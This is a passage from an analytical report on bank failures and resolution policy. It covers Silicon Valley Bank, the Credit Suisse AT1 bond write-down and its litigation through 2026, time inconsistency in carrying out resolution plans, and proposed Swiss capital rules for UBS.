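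The chair of parliament's Treasury Committee asked the responsible minister, Andrew Griffith, whether he would have let some depositors lose money if there had been no buyer. In his reply, HM Treasury's *Silicon Valley Bank UK* (2023), Griffith listed the legal options and said that the authorities had considered several, but he did not answer the question. He also wrote that Friday's announcement had effectively put the bank up for sale. Announcing a harsh plan can thus attract a buyer and so make the plan unnecessary, much as the draft resolution order put pressure on Credit Suisse to accept UBS's offer.

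### Silicon Valley Bank in the United States

The parent, Silicon Valley Bank, had USD 209 billion of assets at the end of 2022. Depositors withdrew more than USD 40 billion on 9 March 2023 and were ready to take out another USD 100 billion the next morning. California's banking regulator closed the bank, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, took control.

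American law normally requires the FDIC to choose the method that costs its insurance fund least. It therefore moved the insured deposits, up to USD 250,000 per depositor, to a newly created bank. It promised uninsured depositors a first payment within a week and a certificate for the rest, which would be worth whatever the FDIC could recover. S&P Global reported that the FDIC received two bids for the bank that weekend, only one of them valid. Accepting that bid would have cost more than liquidating the bank, according to Fortune (2023).

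On Sunday the Treasury Secretary approved an exception to the least-cost rule, which is available when a bank's failure threatens the financial system. This let the FDIC protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same day with USD 110 billion of assets. The FDIC moved both businesses into bridge banks. With the extra time, it received bids from 18 parties for Silicon Valley Bank, and after two weeks it sold the deposits and loans to First Citizens. Shareholders lost everything, and the FDIC's staff expected ordinary bondholders to recover nothing.

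The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors of both banks at USD 16.7 billion, down from the FDIC's estimate of USD 19.2 billion in March 2024. The FDIC is recovering this money from 110 other banks with large uninsured deposits. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, found that the exception had probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from banks outside the 25 largest slowed in the following week, but the review could not determine how these banks would have fared without the exception.

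When First Republic, a slightly larger American bank, failed on 1 May, the authorities did not invoke the exception. JPMorgan Chase took over all the deposits, including the uninsured ones, and the sale cost the insurance fund an estimated USD 13 billion. The authorities could protect every depositor under the ordinary rules because there was a suitable buyer.

### What these cases can show

| Bank | Assets | First plan | What the authorities did | Who paid |
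|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banco Popular | EUR 147 billion | Bail-in | Sale in resolution for EUR 1 | Shareholders, AT1 and Tier 2 bondholders |
| The two Veneto banks | EUR 62 billion together | State recapitalisation, at the banks' request | Liquidation and sale to Intesa for EUR 1 | Shareholders, junior bondholders, Italian state |
| Silicon Valley Bank UK | GBP 11.7 billion | Insolvency | Sale in resolution for GBP 1 | American parent |
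| Silicon Valley Bank | USD 209 billion | Protection for insured deposits only | Resolution with all deposits protected, then sale | Shareholders, bondholders, other banks |
| Credit Suisse | CHF 531 billion | Bail-in | Sale outside resolution for CHF 3 billion | AT1 bondholders, shareholders in part |

Credit Suisse was the only case in the table in which shareholders received anything. Shareholders received nothing even in Italy, where the authorities avoided resolution altogether. Credit Suisse was not the only case that ended with a sale, or the only one in which the authorities departed from a prepared plan.

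The cases also show that authorities are sometimes willing to use resolution. Three authorities did, and two of them cancelled or transferred all the shares of a failing bank within a few days without causing a wider panic. But none carried out an open-bank bail-in, which was the plan for both Banco Popular and Credit Suisse. The successful sales therefore provide little evidence about whether Credit Suisse's customers would have stayed after a bail-in.

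Five rows are too few to give a general rate of plan use, and some of them are linked. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and its British subsidiary were effectively one event, which added to the nervousness before Credit Suisse failed a week later. The same Board decided on the Spanish and Italian banks in the same month. Cases where the authorities improvise probably also attract more attention than small failures that go according to plan.

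Every bank in the table eventually found a buyer, so the table cannot show what authorities do when there is no buyer. The closest evidence is from the first weekend after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when the only valid bid was too expensive. The American authorities went ahead with the resolution but dropped the part that would have imposed losses on depositors.

### Why a good promise may not survive until Sunday

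The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a government might announce a sensible policy and later abandon it. They called this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce in advance but no longer the best to carry out when the time comes, even though the government's goals have not changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

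One of their examples is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build houses there, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. If people believe this, they build elsewhere. But once people have built houses on the plain, the houses are worth protecting. People who expect this build there anyway, and the government builds the dams.

A promise to impose losses on a bank's creditors works in the same way. Its benefit is that they lend more cautiously in the years before a failure. By the Sunday night when a finance minister has to decide whether to keep it, they have already made those loans. Imposing losses then can only influence future lenders to other banks, while any panic would start on Monday morning.

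Silicon Valley Bank's depositors are probably the clearest example. Congress had limited deposit insurance partly so that large depositors would watch their bank's risks. They did not watch closely enough, and on Sunday the government protected them anyway. The Congressional Research Service warns that such protection gives uninsured depositors less reason to worry about risk in future.

Still, a change of plan isn't proof of time inconsistency, because a sensible authority changes its mind when it learns something important. Over the same weekend, the American authorities learned that other banks were under pressure, and the Bank of England learned that HSBC was interested. Kydland and Prescott argued that a government can have good reason to break its promise even without such news.

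Their argument doesn't require a short-sighted government either. A minister who cares equally about the present and the future may still find that most of a promise's benefit has already been gained. In practice, ministers may also care less about later harm because it is uncertain and a successor will have to deal with it, which makes the plan even harder to carry out.

### An invented example with numbers

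The following numbers are invented and do not describe Credit Suisse. Suppose a minister can either resolve a bank or sell it to a competitor. Resolution has a 10 percent chance of causing a crisis that costs 500, so its expected cost is 50. The sale costs 1 now, but it creates a larger bank whose expected later cost to society is 100.

The minister gives later costs a weight *w*. A weight of 1 means that a later loss counts as much as the same loss today, and a weight of 0 means that it doesn't count at all. To the minister, the sale therefore costs 1 + 100*w*. Resolution is the cheaper choice if

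50 < 1 + 100*w*, or *w* > 0.49.

A minister with a weight of 0.2 counts the cost of the sale as 21 and the cost of resolution as 50, and so chooses the sale. At full weight, the sale costs 101, so in this example the minister understands all the facts and still makes a choice that is bad for society.

Suppose that better preparation reduces the risk of a crisis from 10 to 2 percent. Resolution then has an expected cost of 10, and the same minister chooses it over the sale at 21. The minister's break-even risk is 4.2 percent, so cutting the risk from 10 to only 5 percent would halve the plan's expected cost without changing the decision.

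| Change to the example | Cost of resolution | Cost of the alternative to the minister | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with *w* = 0.2 | 50 | 21 | Sale |
| Crisis risk falls to 2 percent | 10 | 21 | Resolution |
| Sale costs 40 now instead of 1 | 50 | 60 | Resolution |
| No buyer, and bankruptcy costs 300 now | 50 | 300 | Resolution |
| Weight on later costs rises to 0.6 | 50 | 61 | Resolution |

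Lowering the execution risk is the most attractive of these changes because it also makes the plan better, but it affects the decision only if the minister believes the risk has fallen. If specialists reduce the true risk to 2 percent but the minister still thinks it is 10, the decision stays the same. Rehearsals that leave out the decision-makers can therefore improve a plan without making its use more likely.

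Lawmakers can also take away the alternatives or make them more expensive. In 2008 the FDIC used the systemic risk exception to help guarantee USD 306 billion of Citigroup's assets while the bank stayed open under its existing owners. In 2010 Congress restricted the exception to banks that the FDIC has already taken over. When the authorities used it again in 2023, they could protect Silicon Valley Bank's depositors but not its shareholders. The authorities kept to the restriction, but such a restriction is weaker where a government can write emergency law over a weekend, as the Swiss government did.

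Removing the alternatives to a plan is dangerous if the plan is worse than expected. If the risk of a crisis turns out to be 40 percent, resolution costs 200, while the sale costs society 101 even at full weight. A law against selling the bank would then force the minister to choose resolution, the worse option. The Congressional Research Service similarly notes that narrower powers under the American exception might prevent a quick response to the next crisis.

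Giving later consequences more weight is harder. No law can make a minister care about the distant future, but a law can make some of the consequences arrive sooner. The American exception requires a written justification from the Treasury Secretary, a GAO review and a special charge on banks to recover the losses. Officials still used the exception in 2023, and took only about two days to decide. But the rules gave them a public record to defend and gave other banks a reason to object.

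### The sale may still have been the right choice

In the invented example, the sale is a mistake because the later cost is 100. If the larger bank added a later cost of only 30, a minister who gave later costs full weight would put the total cost of the sale at 31 and choose it over resolution at 50. We therefore can't tell from a sale alone how much weight the minister gave to later costs. The evidence on Swiss motives fits both a short-sighted decision and a careful one.

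Answering the question for Credit Suisse would require a credible estimate, made before the outcome was known, of how likely a bail-in was to fail and what a failure would have cost in Switzerland and abroad. The sale needs the same kind of estimate, including the chance that it would have failed to stop the run. Its later costs would have to include weaker competition, the loss of a domestic buyer if UBS ever needed one, and the risks that banks take when their lenders expect a rescue. The Financial Stability Board warned that repeated takeovers by large banks could worsen the too-big-to-fail problem, but it did not quantify this.

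Small differences in these estimates can change the answer. In the example, society should prefer the sale if its later cost is below 49. Suppose a crisis at the larger bank would cost 2,000. If the sale makes such a crisis 2 percentage points more likely, the later cost is 40 and the sale is better. At 5 percentage points, the later cost is 100 and resolution is better. Nobody can currently measure one bank merger's effect on the chance of a future crisis precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

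## The AT1 bonds: from the write-down of March 2023 to the courts in 2026

On the evening of 19 March 2023, FINMA ordered Credit Suisse to write off all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about CHF 16 billion. Credit Suisse's shareholders, who would have lost first in a resolution, received UBS shares worth CHF 3 billion. About 3,000 investors challenged the write-down in court. In October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court, which hears appeals against federal authorities such as FINMA, found it unlawful. The Federal Supreme Court now has to decide whether that ruling was right, so one cost of the sale is still unknown.

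### What the bondholders had agreed to

AT1 bonds pay high interest because their holders can lose everything while the bank is still open. FINMA (2023) lists 13 public issues by Credit Suisse, paying between 3 and 9.75 percent. Most of the holders were institutional investors. Some banks' AT1 bonds turn into shares in a crisis, so the investor keeps something, but Credit Suisse's holders had agreed in advance to give up their whole claim without compensation if a certain event occurred.

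One such event was a fall in the bank's CET1 ratio below a fixed level. Swiss rules require a write-down by the time the ratio falls to 7 percent. Credit Suisse had reported a ratio of 14.1 percent at the end of 2022, and nobody argues that it fell to the trigger level.

The contracts also named a "viability event", which did not depend on any fixed ratio. The full judgment, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *B-2334/2023 Teilentscheid vom 1. Oktober 2025* (2025), quotes the definition from a bond of USD 1.5 billion that Credit Suisse issued in December 2020. In both of its versions, the usual ways of improving the bank's capital must be inadequate or unfeasible. In addition, one of these things must happen:

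- **Notice from FINMA.** FINMA tells Credit Suisse that it must write off the AT1 bonds, together with all other capital instruments that can absorb losses, to avoid insolvency or closure.
- **Public support.** Credit Suisse receives an irrevocable promise of extraordinary state support, without which it would have failed. The support must also have, or be about to have, "the effect of improving CSG's capital adequacy". CSG is the holding company, Credit Suisse Group.

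Most of the dispute is about those last few words. The Swiss capital rules required AT1 contracts to provide for a write-down before the bank took any public help. All the parties accept that Credit Suisse's contract was narrower. FINMA had to approve the terms before the bank could sell the bonds, and it did.

### Sunday evening

On Wednesday, UBS had mentioned writing off the AT1 bonds in its page of conditions. On Sunday at 4.24 pm, Credit Suisse emailed FINMA asking it not to write them off. The bank argued that the planned state measures would provide liquidity, not capital, so no viability event had occurred. It also wrote that the deal price did not reflect the write-down, which would therefore be "a gift of ca CHF 16bn" to UBS's shareholders.

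FINMA answered at 6.24 pm that it would issue an order if the bank did not act on its own. Twenty minutes later Credit Suisse asked for the order, probably because it did not want responsibility for breaking its own contracts. At 8 pm a new Article 5a of the emergency ordinance took effect. It allowed FINMA to order a write-down of AT1 capital when the state-guaranteed loans were approved, and set no other conditions. Credit Suisse received the order by email at 10.01 pm. FINMA had announced its intention before it had the emergency power, although it presumably knew that the article was coming.

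Four days later FINMA published its reasons. It said that the contracts provided for a write-down if the bank received extraordinary government support, and that the guaranteed loans were such support. It also relied on the emergency ordinance. The statement did not mention that the support had to improve the bank's capital. FINMA included that requirement in the order itself, where it asserted that the loans had an immediate positive effect on both liquidity and capital.

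### Who lost what

The court later put the face value of the bonds at about CHF 16.5 billion. On the Friday before the sale, the bonds were trading at around 30 percent of face value.

| CHF billion | Shareholders | AT1 bondholders |
|---|---|---|
| Face value | | 16.5 |
| Market value on 17 March | about 7 | about 5 |
| Received in the actual sale | 3 | 0 |
| Received under FINMA's resolution plan | 0 | 0 |
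| Received if UBS's payment had followed the creditor hierarchy | 0 | 3 |

At Friday's prices, the shareholders lost a little over half their investment and the bondholders lost all of theirs. If UBS had paid the same CHF 3 billion to the bondholders instead, they would have received about 18 centimes per franc of face value (calculated in the last row of the table), still less than Friday's price. So the reversed order of losses moved at most CHF 3 billion from bondholders to shareholders. The rest of the write-down strengthened the bank that UBS was buying.

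FINMA and UBS argued in court that the write-down left the AT1 bondholders no worse off, because they would also have received nothing under the prepared plan. FINMA said that a restructuring order and a bankruptcy order were both ready for signature, and that either would have wiped out the AT1 bonds. UBS added that in a bankruptcy the AT1 bondholders would have been paid only after the holders of about CHF 49 billion of bail-in bonds and all the creditors of the subsidiaries.

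This is a strong argument about money, because an investor who would have lost everything on Monday lost little through an order on Sunday. But the argument assumes that a failed sale would have led to resolution or bankruptcy, and the authorities had apparently not agreed on either.

The judges also raised the possibility that FINMA could have carried out the merger as part of a restructuring plan under the Banking Act. FINMA would then have had to cancel all the shares before reducing any creditor's claim, and creditors could have appealed against the plan. They might have argued that FINMA could reduce their claims only as far as the rescue required. Because UBS was willing to pay CHF 3 billion, the AT1 bondholders might then have been left with something.

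The same reasoning creates some legal risk for FINMA's own plan. The plan would have left Credit Suisse with a CET1 ratio of about 44 percent, so AT1 bondholders could have argued that the bank did not need their whole CHF 16.5 billion. Their case would have been weaker than it is now, because the shareholders would have lost everything and the bail-in bondholders, who ranked above the AT1 bondholders, would have had to exchange their claims for shares.

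### The reaction abroad

When markets opened on Monday, the prices of other banks' AT1 bonds fell sharply. The Single Resolution Board and the EU's other main banking authorities said the same day that in the EU, AT1 bonds absorb losses only after shares do. The Bank of England confirmed that AT1 bonds rank ahead of shares in a British resolution or insolvency, and the Hong Kong Monetary Authority described the same order for Hong Kong. These authorities were describing what happens in a resolution or an insolvency, and Credit Suisse was in neither. None of them said that FINMA had broken Swiss law.

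The law made the same thing less likely elsewhere. Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* explains that British and EU law does not require contractual triggers like Credit Suisse's. Legislation there gives the authorities the power to write down or convert AT1 bonds. Switzerland had left this to the contracts, so a bank's choice of wording could limit what its supervisor could do.

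Credit Suisse had warned FINMA on Sunday that the write-down would make it much harder to sell AT1 bonds in future, and for a few months it did. But in November 2023 UBS sold USD 3.5 billion of new AT1 bonds and attracted orders for many times that amount. UBS designed them so that, once its shareholders approved, holders would receive shares instead of losing everything in a write-down. Investors were apparently still willing to buy AT1 bonds, though they had reason to care more about the terms.

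### The decision of 1 October 2025

In the first case to be decided, the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order. Three companies that together held USD 6.4 million of the bonds issued in December 2020 had brought the case. It is one of about 360, according to the court's press release on the judgment, *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025).

#### Who could sue

FINMA argued that the bondholders had no right to appeal. It said the order protected fundamental interests of the state and was therefore outside the court's jurisdiction. It added that it had addressed the order only to Credit Suisse, and that the Banking Act prevents creditors from challenging protective measures for a bank in danger of insolvency, so that they cannot block a rescue.

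The court rejected all three points. It found no direct connection between the order and national security or foreign policy, and noted that the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing in property disputes of this kind. It read the restriction in the Banking Act as covering creditors who suffer only indirectly, through a measure's effect on their bank's finances, whereas here the bank gained exactly what the bondholders lost. The judges added that access to a court is especially important when an authority relies on emergency rules that parliament has not voted on.

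#### Why there was no viability event

The judges treated the bond terms as a private contract. They held that the broader Swiss capital rules were relevant when FINMA approved the terms, but could not change the contract after investors had bought the bonds. On their reading, state support triggered a write-down only if the bank needed that support because its capital was insufficient.

They gave several reasons. The clause refers to capital adequacy, and writing off a bond increases a bank's capital without bringing in any cash, so it makes sense for the trigger to be a lack of capital. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements that weekend, as the Federal Council had told parliament, and FINMA considered the bank solvent. The loss guarantee did not meet the contract's requirement of support for Credit Suisse, because the government gave it to UBS.

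The court also used Credit Suisse's Sunday afternoon email as evidence that the bank and its investors had understood the clause in the same way. This is one of the weaker parts of the judgment, because an email the bank wrote in the middle of a dispute, more than two years after it issued the bonds, is poor evidence of what it meant in 2020.

FINMA and UBS had a better argument, which was that the loans indirectly protected the bank's capital. Without the loans, they argued, Credit Suisse's subsidiaries could not have opened on Monday. Accountants would then have had to value the subsidiaries' assets at quick-sale prices, and much of the holding company's capital would have disappeared.

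The court answered that this argument assumed that bankruptcy was the only alternative to the loans, although FINMA itself had said that a restructuring order was ready to sign. So the prepared resolution plan counted against FINMA. But this part of the judgment is open to criticism too, because resolution would also have needed large central bank loans.

The judges also reasoned that FINMA's reading would remove the difference between capital support and liquidity support, and that Credit Suisse, which had written the clause, could not have used such a surprising interpretation against its investors.

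During the lawsuit, FINMA argued for the first time that the notice version of the viability event had also occurred. The court found no evidence that FINMA had given Credit Suisse the required notice. That version also covered the bank's other capital instruments, yet FINMA had left a USD 2.5 billion Tier 2 bond with the same trigger untouched. FINMA replied that this bond no longer counted as regulatory capital, but the court was not convinced.

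#### Why Article 5a failed

Without a viability event, FINMA's instruction to write down the bonds required Credit Suisse to break its contracts. This was a serious interference with property, which needs a clear basis in law. FINMA cited Article 26 of the Banking Act, which lets it take protective measures such as instructing a bank's managers or stopping the bank's payments. The court held that such measures are temporary and must be aimed mainly at the bank, whereas the write-down permanently cancelled the bondholders' claims.

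That left the emergency ordinance. cdbf.ch's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025), a legal commentary whose title is a machine translation, goes through the court's objections to Article 5a. The court found that Article 5a did not define precisely enough when FINMA could order a write-down. It also accepted the finance minister's description of the takeover as a commercial transaction, and held that such a transaction did not justify emergency law. Under the constitution, the Federal Council must itself decide whether an emergency requires a measure, but Article 5a left that decision to FINMA. Finally, the court considered the write-down an expropriation, for which the constitution requires full compensation.

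#### What the court left open

Revoking the order does not restore the bonds, because Credit Suisse had already carried out the write-down. The court has not yet decided whether anyone must reverse it. The court also did not settle whether shareholders must always take losses before AT1 bondholders when a bank is not in resolution. Investors were angriest that bondholders had taken losses before shareholders, but this played only a small part in the judgment because the court found the write-down unlawful for other reasons.

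### Did the judges read the contract too narrowly?

FINMA (2025) immediately announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court. It described the write-down as part of a package to stabilise Credit Suisse through the merger.

Three academics in the Netherlands, Martino, Perotti and Vos, supported its position on economic grounds in *The Swiss Job Undone*, though they said they had no expertise in Swiss law. They argued that liquidity and capital cannot be separated during a bank run, because a run means people have stopped believing in the value of the bank's assets. If the central bank then lends without good collateral, the public takes on a risk that the bank's own capital should have covered. Lawmakers intended AT1 bonds to absorb losses in this situation, when a bank is unstable but can still recover.

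They also found the result paradoxical, because FINMA could have written off the bonds if the contract had followed the Swiss capital rules, but the court enforced a contract that did not. They suspected that Credit Suisse made the clause narrow on purpose, because investors accept lower interest if a write-down is less likely.

This criticism is good when applied to how Switzerland designed these bonds, but less convincing when applied to the judges. Investors price a bond on its terms, so if the clause lowered the interest rate, they paid for the protection that the court has now confirmed. FINMA could have rejected the wording before the bonds went on sale.

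The cdbf.ch commentary makes a different objection, which may matter more to the Federal Supreme Court. It argues that the lower court looked at the write-down in isolation from the rest of the rescue. UBS's board wanted a safety margin of about CHF 25 billion, made up of the government's CHF 9 billion guarantee and the CHF 16 billion from the AT1 bonds. Without the write-down, either the merger would have failed or the state would have had to guarantee more. The commentary also disputes that the Federal Council gave away its emergency power, because the Council decided that there was an emergency and left the technical decision to the authority that normally makes it.

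Both criticisms make a reversal possible, especially on Article 5a. FINMA seems to have a harder case on the contract, because it has to explain why the terms mention capital adequacy if any large public loan was enough to trigger the write-down.

### The other cases, up to late 2026

The Federal Administrative Court has suspended all the other AT1 cases until the Federal Supreme Court rules (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). In March 2026 the Federal Supreme Court refused a request for access to files. The appeal was still pending on 22 October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

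Some bondholders also sued Switzerland in New York, where an appeal court rejected their case in July 2026 (Frank, 2026, *CS-Übernahme*). Others rely on investment treaties, in which a state promises protections to investors from another country and usually lets them take disputes to international arbitration. A tribunal would apply the treaty, so it could reach a different result from the Swiss courts on the same facts.

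Shareholders have also gone to court and lost. In May 2025 the Federal Supreme Court dismissed a claim against the state from a couple who had bought Credit Suisse shares between 10 and 15 March 2023, according to cdbf.ch's *State responsibility (Act I)*. On 7 October 2025 it dismissed a second claim, from a man who had invested CHF 149,900 between 2014 and 2022. He had received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares and demanded CHF 140,783 in damages, according to the court's press release, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025). He argued that the emergency ordinance was unlawful and that the Federal Council should have acted in the autumn of 2022.

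The written reasons followed only in September 2026. According to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026), the judges accepted that there was an emergency in March 2023 and that the conditions for emergency law were met, though the magazine's commentator thought they had left some questions open. This helps FINMA, because the lower court had doubted that the merger justified emergency law. It does not settle whether Article 5a was precise enough, or whether the state could take the bondholders' claims without compensation. Shareholders had also kept some of their money, which they would have lost in a resolution.

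In October 2026 the government won another case, on bonuses. The finance department had cancelled or reduced the outstanding bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management, and twelve of those affected had won in the Federal Administrative Court in 2025. That court held that the law allowed such measures only while the bank received state aid, which had ended by 11 August 2023, according to its *Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023*. The Federal Supreme Court overturned that ruling and found the cuts lawful, according to finews.ch's *Boni für frühere CS-Kader wurden zu Recht gestrichen* (2026). Bilanz reported that the Supreme Court criticised the lower court for reading the law too narrowly and ignoring what lawmakers had intended.

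FINMA makes much the same complaint about the AT1 judgment, so the bonus ruling slightly improves its chances. But in the bonus case, the judges only had to interpret a law Parliament had passed on bonuses at banks that receive state aid. For the AT1 bonds, FINMA has to rely on a private contract, a general article on protective measures or a few lines of emergency law.

### Who might have to pay

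If the Federal Supreme Court confirms the judgment, the bondholders will still have to show who owes them money and how much. *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* (Clancy and Wilkes, 2025, *Risk.net*) says that UBS could face billions in liabilities "or not".

UBS is the obvious defendant because it took over Credit Suisse's obligations along with the bank and no longer has to service CHF 16.5 billion of bonds. Its position in the lawsuit is a little awkward, since Credit Suisse had insisted that there was no viability event and UBS, as its legal successor, now argues that there was one. A claim for damages would be difficult because Credit Suisse was following an enforceable order. A claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that UBS gained something without a legal basis, seems more promising.

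UBS can answer that the write-down was part of the deal, and that it would have offered less for a bank with another CHF 16.5 billion of debt. Credit Suisse wrote in its email that the price did not reflect the write-down, but it was trying to stop the write-down at the time. UBS had brought up the AT1 bonds four days before that email, so it probably did take them into account.

The other possible payer is the state. Bondholders would have to bring a separate claim against FINMA or the federal government, and a court would have to decide what they had lost. The answer depends on what would have happened without the order:

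| What would have happened otherwise | Loss in CHF billion |
|---|---|
| UBS takes over the bank and honours the bonds | up to 16.5 |
| The bondholders sell at Friday's market price | about 5 |
| UBS's CHF 3 billion goes to the bondholders | 3 |
| FINMA orders the resolution, or the bank goes bankrupt | 0 |

These rough figures show why the prepared plan still matters in court. The better FINMA can prove that it would have ordered a resolution, the smaller the bondholders' loss. cdbf.ch also points out that damages need not equal the face value, and that the bonds might have been worthless by Sunday night without the merger. Friday's price is an imperfect guide too, because investors were already betting on a takeover.

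A large payment by the state would also weaken the Federal Council's case that the sale was cheap for taxpayers. Compensation of CHF 5 billion would be many times the fees the government received for its guarantees.

### Emergency law in place of a prepared procedure

Much of the AT1 dispute is about matters for which the Banking Act has rules in a resolution, such as who loses first and what creditors can win on appeal. Those rules did not cover the sale, so officials had to write a replacement, Article 5a, in a few days, and FINMA used it two hours after it took effect. In the lower court's view, Article 5a lacked most of what a law needs before the state can take someone's property: clear conditions, a decision by the responsible authority and compensation.

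The sale replaced the legal risk of a resolution with a different legal risk that took longer to appear. That may still have been a reasonable exchange, because on Sunday night a run on the bank was certain and a lawsuit was only likely, and the judges' decision two and a half years later did not undo the takeover. Prepared procedures can also lead to lawsuits, and a bail-in of CHF 57 billion of bonds would have given many more investors a reason to sue.

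The final ruling will affect how willing governments are to use emergency law in the next crisis. If the Federal Supreme Court approves the write-down, future governments will know that they can impose losses by decree and defend the decision afterwards, which makes it easier to set aside a prepared plan. If it rejects the write-down, improvising becomes riskier. But Martino and colleagues warn that the risk of losing in court also gives supervisors, who already tend to wait too long because they fear causing a panic, another reason to delay. They believe that doubts about FINMA's legal powers were a major reason it acted so late on the AT1 bonds.

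## Swiss law since 2023 and whether UBS could be resolved

UBS is the only global systemically important bank left in Switzerland, and no other Swiss bank is large enough to rescue it as UBS rescued Credit Suisse.

At the end of 2023 UBS had about USD 1.7 trillion of assets, nearly twice Switzerland's annual output. Credit Suisse's assets before it failed were about two thirds of annual output. The public support offered in March 2023, CHF 257 billion, was almost half of Credit Suisse's assets, and the same share of UBS's would be about CHF 700 billion. This comparison is crude, because UBS might need less help or have better collateral, but a rescue of that size would strain a country of nine million people. UBS also does much of its business in dollars, which the SNB cannot create.

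Switzerland therefore needs a workable resolution plan more than it did in 2023, but its ministers would also have more reason to fear using one. If customers left even after a bail-in, the country would lose its dominant bank and have no competitor of similar size to take over the business.

### Why Tarullo expected the authorities to hesitate

Daniel Tarullo, a Harvard law professor, oversaw bank regulation at the US Federal Reserve from 2009 to 2017. In *Swiss Too-Big-To-Fail Approach and the Feasibility of Resolution* (2023), an opinion for the Swiss finance department, he saw "a very good chance" that the authorities would decline to resolve UBS if it got into serious trouble.

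He argued that a global bank is most likely to fail when the whole financial system is under stress. Even a modest chance that resolution will set off a full crisis can then look too dangerous. The plan may provide enough cash and convertible debt on paper, but customers don't know what the bank will look like in a year, and they can leave before the new capital restores their confidence. Revenue then drops, the bank has to sell assets cheaply, and its business collapses even if it is still solvent.

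Tarullo also raised the problem of finding a buyer for UBS. A foreign bank could step in, but Swiss politicians might resist losing their last global bank, and the buyer's own supervisors would have to agree. In 2008, for example, British authorities refused to let Barclays buy Lehman Brothers. Without a buyer, Tarullo thought, the Swiss government might find a state rescue "the least bad" choice, however unpopular.

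Tarullo's argument is a judgement about how officials behave under pressure, and he did not test UBS's plan. He also wrote before the Financial Stability Board and the parliamentary committee had reported. His main example, Credit Suisse, is an imperfect guide to UBS because the Swiss authorities had an alternative when they rejected resolution. Tarullo called his argument probabilistic and said that good planning makes a resolution at least slightly more likely.

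He concluded that Switzerland should put at least as much effort into preventing UBS from reaching that weekend as into planning for it. He suggested a team of about thirty supervisors for UBS alone, and a power to order changes of management or sales of businesses at a bank that keeps failing to fix its problems. He also proposed that a long fall in the share price should oblige FINMA to investigate and report, though not to act automatically. Credit Suisse would have met that condition well before October 2022.

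He also recommended that FINMA, the SNB and the finance department regularly rehearse a crisis at UBS together, with people who know how markets react. The heads of the three institutions had not discussed the November 2022 valuation exercise together.

Preparing for recovery and preparing for resolution can conflict. Resolution planners like to keep cash in each foreign subsidiary so that the subsidiary can survive on its own. A bank that is still trying to save itself needs to move that cash to wherever customers are withdrawing, as Credit Suisse did in October 2022. Tarullo offered no general answer and left FINMA to decide how to balance the two.

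### What the government proposed

The Federal Council published its report on banking stability in April 2024 and agreed the outline of its reform in June 2025, after the parliamentary committee had reported. Swissinfo summarised the June plan as stricter capital requirements, more powers for FINMA and personal accountability for bank executives. The government then split the reform into several bills and ordinances. The Federal Department of Finance's overview, *Too Big To Fail*, lists these with their supporting documents. By late November 2026 parliament had not passed any of the main measures.

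| Measure | Position in late November 2026 | Obstacle of March 2023 it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public liquidity backstop | A Council of States committee supports it | Loans needed an emergency decree | The authorities can still refuse to lend |
| Capital for foreign subsidiaries | Council of States and a National Council committee back 90 percent | Selling subsidiaries at a loss would have weakened the parent bank | Customers can leave a well-capitalised bank |
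| Fines and early intervention | Consultation closed on 19 November | FINMA had few ways to enforce its demands | FINMA has to be willing to act |
| Collateral prepared for the SNB | Consultation closed on 19 November | Credit Suisse had too little usable collateral | Banks may still be afraid to borrow |
| More resolution strategies | Consultation closed on 19 November | The plan offered only an open-bank bail-in | No Swiss buyer for UBS |
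| AT1 bonds | Federal Council postponed its changes | FINMA depended on the wording of contracts | Doubt about FINMA's legal power |

### Capital for foreign subsidiaries

The most expensive proposal concerns the parent bank, which was the weakest company in the Credit Suisse group. A Swiss parent bank can pay for its foreign subsidiaries largely with borrowed money. It must cover about 45 percent with its own common equity, according to the Bundesblatt (2026), the official gazette where the government published its bill.

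Suppose the parent records a foreign subsidiary at 100, and must back it with 45 of equity but can borrow the other 55. If the subsidiary loses 40 in value, the parent's equity falls by 40, but the equity it needs for the subsidiary falls by only 18. The remaining 22 has to come out of the capital that protects the parent's other business. If the parent had to back the subsidiary entirely with equity, the requirement would also fall by 40, and the capital protecting its other business would be unchanged.

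The same arithmetic applies when a bank sells a subsidiary for less than its recorded value. Credit Suisse could not sell important foreign businesses during its crisis because the sales would have put the parent below its capital requirements. According to the Federal Council's *Too-big-to-fail regulations* (2026), its 22 April announcement of the bill, full backing would let a bank sell such businesses while it still runs its own affairs.

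So this measure is mainly meant to prevent a resolution. It would help less once a resolution is under way, because the bail-in creates a large amount of new equity.

The government estimated that full backing and the accompanying ordinance would raise the common equity of UBS's parent bank by about USD 20 billion. Had the rules applied from the start of 2026, UBS would have been short by only about USD 9 billion, presumably because it already held more than the existing rules required. The bank would have seven years to adjust, provided parliament did not delay the bill. The government expected a CET1 ratio of 15.5 percent at group level, similar to the current ratios of UBS's international competitors.

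#### The dispute with UBS

UBS rejected the proposal in January 2026. According to FX News Group's *UBS responds to Federal Council’s consultation on amendment to the Banking Act*, the bank supported drawing lessons from Credit Suisse but said that full deduction went far beyond the government's 2024 proposal and was neither proportionate nor in line with international standards. The Swiss Bankers Association objected in particular to the exclusion of AT1 bonds, which count as loss-absorbing capital under the existing rules.

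FINMA (2026) replied in April that regulators around the world had for more than two decades regarded this way of funding subsidiaries, known as double leverage, as a risk. It left politicians to weigh the interests of UBS's shareholders against the risks to taxpayers. The Swiss National Bank (2026) called full backing a proportionate and targeted fix for a significant weakness in the rules.

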